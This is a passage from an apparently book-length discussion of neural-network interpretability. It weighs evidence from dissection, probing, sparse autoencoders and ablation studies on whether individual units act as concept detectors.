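Network Dissection also tests whether units are more meaningful than other directions in a layer. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in layer 5 with 256 random combinations of them, which together formed a rotation of the layer. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer different concepts than the original, whereas it should have matched about as many if most directions were as meaningful as units. Smaller rotations caused a smaller drop.

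The rotation barely reduced the network's accuracy. When the researchers retrained the later layers on the rotated activity, the network classified 51.7 per cent of scenes correctly, compared with 51.9 per cent after the same retraining without a rotation. So training had aligned concepts with units, even though the network could do the task nearly as well without that alignment.

This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that random directions looked as meaningful as single units. The longer paper suggests that the 2013 study missed the difference between them because it relied on top images. Judging by its top images, one of the rotated directions seemed to detect heads consistently, but across the whole dataset it overlapped less with heads than the best single unit did.

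The result is good evidence that units are better than random directions, at least in this kind of network. But it relies on the same lenient standard of 0.04 for counting concepts, and it doesn't show whether well-chosen directions would do better than units.

### A Monarch butterfly detector

Before Network Dissection, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that networks trained only to recognise scenes develop units that detect objects. They looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most and called it an object detector if people gave more than 75 per cent of them the same label. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared this criterion with several others, mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network classified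 correctly.

One of the other measures compares a unit's average activation for one category, A, with its average for everything else, B:

selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B)

In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on this measure. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their top 60 images.

The formula gives high scores so easily because it doesn't account for how many photographs are in each group. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 for every Monarch butterfly and for 5 per cent of the other photographs, and 0 for the rest. The averages are 2 and 0.1, so its selectivity is about 0.9. The collection has 1,241 Monarchs, while 5 per cent of the other photographs is about 36,000, so only about 3 per cent of the photographs that make the unit fire show a Monarch.

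One real unit, fc6.1199, scored 0.92 for Monarchs on this measure. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, so it easily qualifies as a detector by the 2014 criterion. But those 59 are only 5 per cent of the Monarch photographs. If any activation above zero counts, the unit's recall rises to 94 per cent, but it also fires for about 120,000 other photographs and its precision falls to about 1 per cent.

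Gale and colleagues also looked for the best compromise, the threshold that maximises

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

where specificity is the share of other photographs for which the unit stays below the threshold. They report that more than 99 per cent of the photographs above even this threshold were not Monarchs. (Their other figures for the unit imply slightly less, just under 99 per cent at most.)

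Much of this is due to how rare Monarchs are. A unit that fired for 90 per cent of Monarchs and 2 per cent of other photographs would have a precision of only 7 per cent, though it would be very useful to later layers, which can combine it with other evidence. Each ImageNet photograph has a single label, so firing for a butterfly on a flower may count as a false alarm if the label names the flower. Neither point explains why the unit misses so many Monarchs when the threshold is high, or why 72 of them don't activate it at all.

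No unit tested came close to firing precisely when its concept was present. The best result was for another Monarch unit, which 8 per cent of Monarch photographs activated more strongly than any photograph of something else did. The three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses, taken from two newer networks, did no better, and none met the 2014 criterion.

However, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2014 that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, had units that were perfectly selective for one letter or word. These units appeared when the network had to remember several words at once, but not when it handled one word at a time. Bowers suggested that separate units stop the patterns for different words from blending. An image classifier identifies only one image at a time, so such units may be less useful there, though Gale and colleagues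 note that the recurrent networks were also much smaller.

They concluded that these image classifiers do not learn object detectors, though they admitted that how selective a detector has to be is partly a matter of terminology. They think fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. If so, the unit might fire exactly when that feature is present. Precision and recall measure how well a unit's firing matches a particular description, so a bad score may mean that the description is wrong. But Wilczek's defender would then have to say what the feature is and test the new description on other photographs.

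### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The choice of test material can also change what a unit seems to detect. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model whose final layer summarises each sentence in 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. When they ranked questions from the website Quora by the activation of neuron 221, the top ones were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and in the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of pockets and bags.

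Each list of top sentences, seen alone, suggests a fairly precise detector. The researchers tested 25 neurons on four collections of text and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Annotators also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or a random sample. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the random samples.

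Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the 768-dimensional space, and similar sentences cluster within that region. As with photographs, the sentences that score highest along almost any direction may therefore come from one cluster.

Neurons did no better than random directions here, whereas rotating AlexNet's units removed most of their labels. But these 768 numbers are not feed-forward units, and there is no more reason to expect concepts to line up with them than with single numbers in the residual stream. The annotators also saw only top sentences, and looking only at top examples had made the rotated head detector look better than it was.

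A neuron can carry some information about a word across its whole range of activation without being a detector for that word. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. In 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, depending on the collection, the word became steadily more or steadily less common from the lowest-activation group to the highest, compared with about 1.7 per cent expected by chance. In 1.6 per cent of pairs, the trend went in the same direction in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

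### Descriptions written by a language model

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to write the descriptions of GPT-2's units and to test them. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains the steps. GPT-4 first receives the passages that activate a unit most, with the activation for each token, and writes a short description. A separate copy then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the unit's activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

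The scores were mostly low and fell further in later layers. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, so a typical description there accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. OpenAI reported, in an announcement with the same title as the paper, that over 1,000 units scored at least 0.8. When Bills's group searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe, the average score rose to 0.718. This fits the view that features are directions, although the search selected directions that scored highly.

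Even a description with a high score can be too broad. In a typical test, the score came from ten passages, five that activated the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit fires for "2000" but never for "2001", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to both. The test reveals the mistake only if one of the passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5 per cent, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score. EleutherAI, a research group, also criticises this kind of scoring because random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad.

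Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the paper that gave the "2000" example. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 units that scored at least 0.8, about the top half per cent. For each unit, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, then put each in a sentence to see whether the unit fired. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that made the unit fire and checked whether those fitted the description.

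On average, the units fired for 64 per cent of the words that fitted their descriptions (recall), and 50 per cent of the tokens that made them fire fitted the descriptions (precision). Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they are grading the description's predictions. A unit described as responding to days of the week, for example, fired for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another. The descriptions were still informative, since the score combining precision and recall fell from 0.56 to zero when the researchers paired units with descriptions at random. But among these 300 units, a higher score from GPT-4 was not associated with better results on the new test.

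They also checked whether changing a unit's activation changed the model's answers in the way the unit's description implied. For a unit said to detect years, they could give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and set the unit to the value it had for a different year. If the model relied on the unit to identify the year, its answer should change to match. They found little or no such effect.

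### Testing a description on new images

In vision, a researcher can test a description of a unit by making pictures that fit it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for units in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers. To exclude units without a clear preference, they keep a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times its median. They then group similar parts of the unit's top 20 images and use CLIP to propose concepts for each group. Finally, they use an image generator to make new pictures of each concept. A concept passes if enough of these pictures activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs do.

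The images that most excited one unit suggested two possible concepts, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26 per cent of the generated pictures of beards strongly excited the unit, compared with 98 per cent of the pictures of curly coats. Someone who saw only the top images would have had no good reason to reject the beard interpretation.

For ResNet-50, the new method's average success rate was 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier method and 45 per cent for Network Dissection. The new method's average is higher partly because it excludes concepts with low success rates. Without this step, the average was 73 per cent, still a clear improvement, though it covers only the units that passed the first filter. The method did less well on a network trained on satellite images, which look quite different from the generator's pictures.

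The test measures recall at a strict threshold but not precision, so a unit that responded equally strongly to curly coats and bowls of noodles would pass for either concept. Testing whether a unit fires only when its concept is present would require pictures of many other things, especially things that resemble the concept.

### Whether weak activations are noise

Wilczek's defender could reply that most of these false alarms are weak and that later layers ignore them. The unit would then count as firing only when its activation is high, where precision is often good. Superposition gives this reply some support, because in the pentagon network each feature produces small false readings of its neighbours, which a negative bias can remove.

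However, weak activations can add up. Suppose 100 units each have a stray activation of 0.5, and a later unit gives each of them a weight of 1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 5 in either direction, which could have little effect on the later unit. If all the weights are 1, the total is 50, more than a single strong activation of 20 would contribute.

To find out, researchers could set every activation below some threshold to zero and see how much the network's answers change on ordinary inputs. They would need to do this for a whole layer as well as for single units, because the weak activations might matter only together. They could also swap the weak activations between inputs, which would keep their average level the same but destroy any information they carried. If neither change affected the answers much, the reply would be right.

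Bills's group devised a related test, which Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring. It replaces a unit's activations with those predicted from its description and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move:

score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the unit's average activation)

If weak activations don't affect later layers, a description that captures only the strong ones should score close to 1 on the ablation test. That test took a lot of computation, so the group mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. This counts slightly against the reply that weak activations are harmless, because descriptions that missed only harmless activity should have scored higher on ablation than on correlation. But correlation also depends mostly on the large activations, so the two scores might agree anyway.

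A bigger problem is that the reply addresses false alarms but not misses. The threshold that gives fc6.1199 a precision of 98 per cent excludes 1,182 of the 1,241 Monarchs, and AlexNet classified all of those photographs correctly. If the unit's weaker activations are noise, the network recognised 95 per cent of these butterflies without using the unit. Otherwise, the network must also handle activations of the same strength from thousands of photographs of other things.

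## What probes find in single units and in groups of units

A layer can hold information in several units together, so a search for the one unit that matches a concept can miss it. AlexNet may have recognised most of its Monarchs using information held this way. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activity.

They first freeze the network, so that its weights can't change, and run labelled examples through it. For each example they record a layer's activations, h, and they then fit a classifier such as

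p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights w and bias b. The researchers then test the probe on examples they left out of the training. This probe is linear, because its answer depends only on a weighted sum of the activations, which a unit in the next layer could also compute.

A search through single units can miss information that two units carry together. Let t be how cluttered a picture is, from 0 to 9, with each level equally common. Suppose the first unit's activation is t + 1 for dog pictures and t for other pictures, while the second's is t for dog pictures and t + 1 for others. The first unit's activation then runs from 1 to 10 for dogs and from 0 to 9 for everything else, so the best possible threshold is right only 55 per cent of the time. The second unit does no better. But the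 first activation minus the second is always 1 for dogs and −1 for other pictures, so a probe with weights (1, −1) is always right, even though neither unit has a template for dogs in any useful sense.

### Easier to read with depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe after each of the 16 main blocks of ResNet-50 to predict which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a photograph belonged to. The probes' error fell from 94 per cent after the first block to 31 per cent after the last, rising only once, by one percentage point. The network was not directly trained to make the classes easy to separate in its middle layers.

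Some of this improvement may come from layer size. Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to one number, so the first probe received 256 numbers and the last received 2,048. But the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so size can't be the whole explanation.

As with signals from the retina, the input already contains the information, and later layers only make it easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognise the lion only from the photograph.

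As with the autoencoder latents that Heap and colleagues studied, a good probe score is not always a sign of learning. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across layers that still had their random starting weights, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU.

These results fit Wilczek's picture of vision, in which later layers represent more abstract things. They can't test his claim about neurons, because a probe that can use the whole layer could give the same answers even if someone rotated the layer's activations. To learn anything about single units, researchers have to limit the probe to some of the units.

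### Probes that may use only a few units

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited a probe to k units of a feed-forward layer. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one unit's activation. They looked for units that fire if a feature is present and ideally only if it is, which is very close to Wilczek's condition.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" examined seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and about 12,000 to 524,000 feed-forward units. It tested more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten collections. Some features described a whole passage, such as whether it was in French or in the programming language Go. Others described a word's grammar, its capital letters, its place in a mathematical formula, or facts about a named person.

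A layer of the largest model has 16,384 units, which makes about 10²⁹ possible groups of eight. That is too many to test, so the researchers compared several ways of choosing groups. One very simple method ranks units by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature. It did nearly as well as much slower methods. The table gives this method's results, using the best layer for each feature and model and then averaging. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

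| Units the probe may use | F1, chosen units | F1, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

One well-chosen unit therefore carries much of the information, and seven more add only a little. This supports Wilczek's account better than the low precision of the Monarch units does. But many of the features were present in between a tenth and a half of the test examples, far more often than in ordinary text, which raises precision. A probe that always predicted the feature was present would score 0.67 on a feature present in half the examples. The result for eight random units also suggests that traces of most features are spread widely through a layer.

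Single units were best at detecting features of a whole passage, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues found units for French, for Go and for text from the US patent office. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one unit in a middle layer of the billion-parameter model responded to it only in Go. Each of these units seems to track a single feature, although the researchers stress how hard this is to prove. The French unit also fired at French names in English text, and many of the units for code stopped firing inside programmers' comments.

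Probes for two-word phrases gave a very different result. A probe for "social security" had to distinguish it from phrases that contained only one of the two words, and for each of 21 two-word phrases, many single units could make this kind of distinction almost perfectly. However, the same units responded to many unrelated phrases when they were run on a much wider range of text. For one unit, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in ten billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe". The probe had found a real difference between the examples it was given, but "detector of *prime factors*" would have been a poor description of a unit like this.

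Three such units together detected "social security" much better than one. Each also responded to many other phrases, but they shared few of those phrases, so adding their activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else. In a simplified version, each unit has an activation of 3 for "social security" and 4 for a different unrelated phrase, which doesn't activate the other two. Each unit alone responds more strongly to its unrelated phrase, but the three activations add up to 9 for "social security" and only 4 for each unrelated phrase. The superposition hypothesis predicts this pattern, and the researchers thought it was the first example of superposition among the units of a full-scale language model.

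A probe may also need several units because the model represents a concept by combining simpler ones, as the family-tree network does. A model might represent living female footballers with one unit for living people, one for women and one for footballers. A probe limited to one of these units would do badly, even though each unit has a clear meaning.

For some properties, even small groups of units were not enough for an accurate probe. Probes that distinguished true statements from false ones kept improving until they could use about 1,024 units, at which point the probe on the best layer reached 90 per cent accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected something like a general reaction to unexpected words rather than falsehood.

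Units have some advantage over random directions. In the early layers of the billion-parameter model, the 50 best units for a two-word phrase predicted it better than the 50 best random combinations of units. This comparison, like Bau and colleagues' rotation of AlexNet, tested units only against random directions.

### What changes in larger models

On average, larger models needed fewer units to represent a feature, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few units as the models grew, while there was hardly any change for parts of speech and two-word phrases. For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest units.

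Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations, which have opposite effects on the scores of single units. A larger model can learn rarer features and represent some of them with a single unit. It can also split a broad feature into finer ones. A small model might have one unit for words in capitals, where a larger one has separate units for abbreviations, shouting and constants in computer code. The probe for capitals would then need more units in the larger model, even though each unit's meaning had become more precise. A falling score for single units may therefore mean that the researcher's categories are now too coarse, rather than that the units have become harder to understand. All seven models came from one family, and the largest is small by 2026 standards, so it is unclear how far these patterns hold in other models.

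### Coordinates and concept vectors

The features so far have been either present or absent, as Wilczek's templates require. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed for quantities instead. They ran the names of about 40,000 places through the Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the residual stream. They did the same for places in the United States and in New York City, and also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

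In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in position for places around the world, but only 36 per cent for places in New York. It accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in historical figures' dates. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units did barely better, and for New York they did worse. This suggests that a weighted sum of the units' activations is enough to recover most of the information they contain about place and date.

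A probe could pass this test even if the model had no map. The model might have a separate direction for each country, and the probe could learn to add up those directions with each country's latitude as the weight, which would place every town at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each town, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true position than its own prediction was. By chance this would be 50 per cent. It was 7 per cent for towns in countries included in the training data and 16 per cent for towns in countries left out. The probe put the left-out countries in roughly the right compass direction from the others but in the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe must learn to convert into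 latitude and longitude.

They then used the probes to find single units, which they call space neurons and time neurons. The weighted sum that such a unit computes from a name rises or falls with the place's position or the event's date, like the needle of a gauge. The unit carries intelligible information, but Wilczek's description hardly applies to it, because there is no one place that it matches and no moment at which its concept is "present".

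In vision, the nearest counterpart to these probes is the concept activation vector, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). A researcher collects pictures of stripes, say, along with some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish them from a layer's activity. The classifier's weights, v, are the concept vector for stripes. Nobody has to have thought of the concept when training the network, because the examples define it afterwards. The method then measures whether a small step along v would raise the score of a class such as "zebra":

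S = ∇s(h)·v

Here s(h) is the zebra score that the later layers compute from the activity h. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, stripes score 0.8 for that class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, contrasts this method with saliency maps, which highlight pixels. With a concept vector, researchers can ask, for example, whether the idea of a woman affected a prediction of "doctor".

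The score also depends on the later layers, which an ordinary probe does not use. But v can have a weight for every unit in the layer, so the method would work equally well if no single unit responded to stripes.

### Raw activity against autoencoder latents

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder are closer to a network's real concepts than its units are, a probe trained on the latents should need fewer examples and be less easily misled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another.

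For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They compared this approach with five standard methods that used the model's raw activity. To avoid picking the best method by its test score, they imagined a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then runs the final test. They checked whether adding the latents to this researcher's options improved the final result.

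Giving the researcher the option of using latents did not improve the average result. With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen latents for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse on average. Latents gave no average advantage when examples were few, when one class was rare, or when some of the labels were wrong. They often did worse than raw activity when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

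A single latent identified the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.999. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its automatic description was "mentions of living rooms", but it seems to have been specific to the English words.

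An earlier report found a small advantage for probes on latents over probes on raw activity, but Kantamneni and colleagues think weak baselines may explain it. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a text, those on latents did better on 2.2 per cent of tasks. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the latents could come from any token and the raw activity still came from the last, then fell to 8.7 per cent when the raw-activity probes could also use every token. A later survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), agrees that the choice of baseline mattered here, but warns against explaining every positive result this way, since the studies also differed in their latents and classifiers.

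Two papers from 2026 help to locate the problem. *SynthSAEBench* used artificial activity built from known features, so the right answers were certain. Linear probes on the raw activity reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, autoencoder latents matched raw activity on one test, at 92.21, but did not beat it on any. A slower method, which computes a new sparse description for each input instead of using an encoder, reached 92.38. On eight datasets with a smaller Gemma model, this method beat the autoencoder by an average of 1.2 percentage points and raw activity by 0.2.

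These differences are small, but they suggest that part of the fault lies with the encoder rather than with the idea of sparse directions. The loss also seems modest in image models. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained probes to sort pictures into 100 classes. For two of its three models, nearly all the probes were more than 90 per cent accurate, whether they used raw features or latents. Probes for the third model, CLIP, were less accurate.

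These results weaken the assumption that a latent with a sensible label is the network's own version of that concept, but they don't refute the view that features are directions. A linear probe on raw activity is itself a direction, fitted to suit the task, so it would be hard to beat even with a perfect list of features. Kantamneni and colleagues make much the same point about their own test.

### What the probe may have learned instead

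A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, even if the network's activity doesn't encode the property being tested. A probe trained to label words as nouns or verbs, for example, could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the activity identified only the word and contained nothing about grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore treat a probe's results as depending on both the probe's ability to learn and the information in the network's activity.

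Hewitt and Liang use a control task to check whether a probe is memorising labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabelling the whole text to match. "Walk" might be labelled an adverb wherever it occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that does well on them must be memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so the term here describes a probe, not a unit. They found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy on the real task.

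Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe scored about 94 per cent on real parts of speech and 74 per cent on random ones. That would make it the least trustworthy of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The random labels depend only on which word is present, and a network's activity usually contains that information.

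A better control targets the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state was. To control for this, the researchers trained new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed these by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

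Sparse probes are less able to memorise their training labels. A probe on one unit has only a weight and a bias, and held-out examples should expose a unit that matched the training labels by luck. But even the simplest probe can pick up a correlate that is present in both the training and the held-out data. One latent in Kantamneni and colleagues' study distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, and the machine-written samples were more likely to end in a full stop. A probe on the raw activity had learned the same correlation. A control with random labels would not have caught this, because the full stops did predict the correct label.

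A probe shows what a researcher can read from the activity, but not what later layers do with it. The invented dog unit would pass any probing test even though it has no outgoing weights. Gurnee and Tegmark say that accurate probes don't imply that a model uses the information. When Gurnee and colleagues removed single units that predicted facts about people, the model's answers barely changed.

Probing therefore supports a more modest claim than Wilczek's. Trained networks contain readable information about many concepts. Occasionally one unit holds nearly all the information about a concept, as with French or Go, but more often a probe can read the concept better from several units together than from any one of them.

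## Whether the network uses a unit as a concept

Recordings and probes don't establish whether later layers use the information a unit carries. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a unit for addition would have to be active whenever the network adds, and removing it would have to make the network fail at sums it could do before. Freiesleben accepts that real cases will usually meet these conditions only approximately.

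The small network that counts black spots meets both conditions exactly. Each hidden unit turns on when a particular pair of neighbouring pixels is black, and the output subtracts the hidden units' activations from the number of black pixels. If we switch off the unit for the first pair, the network counts three spots in the row 1 1 1 0 1 instead of two. It overcounts by one in every row whose first two pixels are black and counts all other rows correctly. But this network was designed by hand, and trained networks are much less tidy.

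### Freiesleben's case against single units

Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts, along with others that no human uses, but that they probably do not store them in individual units. (He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.)

His main evidence that networks learn something general is that engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to a related one with few new examples. This would hardly work if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. Concept vectors suggest that some of what networks learn is familiar to people. For instance, they showed that one image classifier relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines and that another associated aprons with women.

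Freiesleben's case against single units starts from the weaknesses of optimised images and of Network Dissection, which labels a unit with the concept that best overlaps its most active areas. Even in the network with the most labelled units, a ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts in the collection matched any unit, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Neither method tests the effect of removing a unit. Some of the same researchers tested this in 2018, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. By Freiesleben's account, overall accuracy barely changed, and accuracy on particular classes fell by about 8 per cent on average, with an extreme case of 50 per cent. He infers that removing all 37 "airplane" units would probably also do little harm.

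That inference is the weakest step in his argument. If 37 units carry much the same information, the network can rely on the others when one is removed, so we can't infer much from that about the damage from removing them all. His conditions also have an odd consequence. Suppose a network has one unit that meets both of them for dogs, and we add an exact copy that feeds the same later units. Removing either one may now change nothing, in which case, by his conditions, neither represents dogs any more, although the network has lost nothing. The natural response is that the pair represents dogs. That is compatible with Freiesleben's conclusion about individual units, but makes it less dramatic than it sounds.

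### Räz's more favourable reading

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, interprets much the same evidence more optimistically. He focuses on concepts that nobody labelled but that help a network predict several classes. For example, a network trained only to name scenes seems to have learned something like "airplane" because aeroplanes help it recognise both airfields and hangars. Räz takes this as evidence that networks learn how concepts bear on one another, and so learn something about what the concepts mean as well as which pictures they apply to.

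But he calls detecting such concepts unreliable, because a person has to specify or recognise each one from a limited set of examples. The network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars when people see a plane. The philosopher W. V. Quine similarly argued, in discussing translation, that pointing at examples does not settle what a word refers to.

Freiesleben overstates Räz's position by saying that Räz finds the evidence for concepts in individual units compelling. Räz writes that the representation of concepts is not confined to individual neurons. The two disagree mainly about how much the successes in finding concepts in individual units show.

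Räz proposes using several methods together, because agreement between methods with different faults should raise our confidence. He thinks feature visualisation and concept vectors are independent enough for this, because only the first depends on optimising an image. However, they share the fault that worries him most. A person who sees planes in the optimised image will also collect photographs of planes to define the concept vector, so both methods will give the answer "plane" even if the network is detecting shiny tubes. His other proposal, artificial datasets in which researchers control and label the intermediate concepts, deals with this better because the pictures can include tubes that are not planes.

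### Selective units matter no more than others

In the most influential ablation study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks needed the units that looked like detectors. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. They fixed one unit at a time at zero and measured how much the network's error rose on test data. They then compared this rise with the unit's class selectivity, the measure on which a Monarch butterfly unit scored 0.92, here calculated for the class that activated each unit most strongly.

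In the digit network, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.095), and removing many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. The ImageNet network gave a similar result.

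Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as the researchers removed units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new photographs also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Heavy reliance on a few units was therefore a sign of poor learning in these experiments.

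Class selectivity is a poor measure of whether a unit has a template, so this result is weaker evidence against Wilczek than it appears. A perfect curve detector would score close to zero if curves were equally common in every class of photograph. Early layers contain many edge and curve detectors, which help to identify nearly every class, so it is not surprising that the least class-selective units there matter most to the network's performance. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features. According to a later review, Ukita (2018) measured it for one simple feature, orientation, and found that removing strongly selective units did more damage than removing weakly selective ones.

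### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network has another limitation. The rest of the network learned its weights with that unit present, so ablation cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They used

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

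where a negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them.

The researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet to classify small photographs from Tiny ImageNet. With normal training, its average selectivity was 0.35, meaning that a typical unit responded about twice as strongly to the class that activated it most as to the rest. A moderate penalty on selectivity reduced this to 0.22, or about 1.6 times as strongly, and test accuracy rose from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with normal training. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers could remove nearly all class selectivity with a drop in accuracy of about two percentage points.

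Rewarding selectivity did harm even at the lowest setting they tried. At the highest, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25 per cent.

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its features, so that combinations of units became selective while single units did not. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most class-selective direction they could find. The selectivity of these directions also fell as the penalty grew, so rotation was not the whole explanation. In the last two convolutional layers, however, their selectivity barely changed. The network still had to predict a class, and class information near the output seems to have remained in directions that the penalty on single units did not constrain.

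These results show that image classifiers can do without units tuned to the classes they predict, but the researchers neither measured nor removed units for wheels, fur or curves, so the networks may still need those. Test accuracy may also miss some trade-offs. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that less selective networks were more robust to natural damage to pictures, such as blur, while Freiesleben notes that more selective ones could be harder to fool with adversarial examples.

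### Four units for a ski resort

In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), David Bau and colleagues used ablation to test units they had already labelled with Network Dissection. They focused on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one impaired the network's ability to recognise it.

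The four most important units for ski resorts responded to things typical of ski resorts, such as snow. Removing these four reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent (guessing would give 50 per cent). Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 per cent, but accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Keeping only those 20 units and removing the other 492 left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7 per cent.

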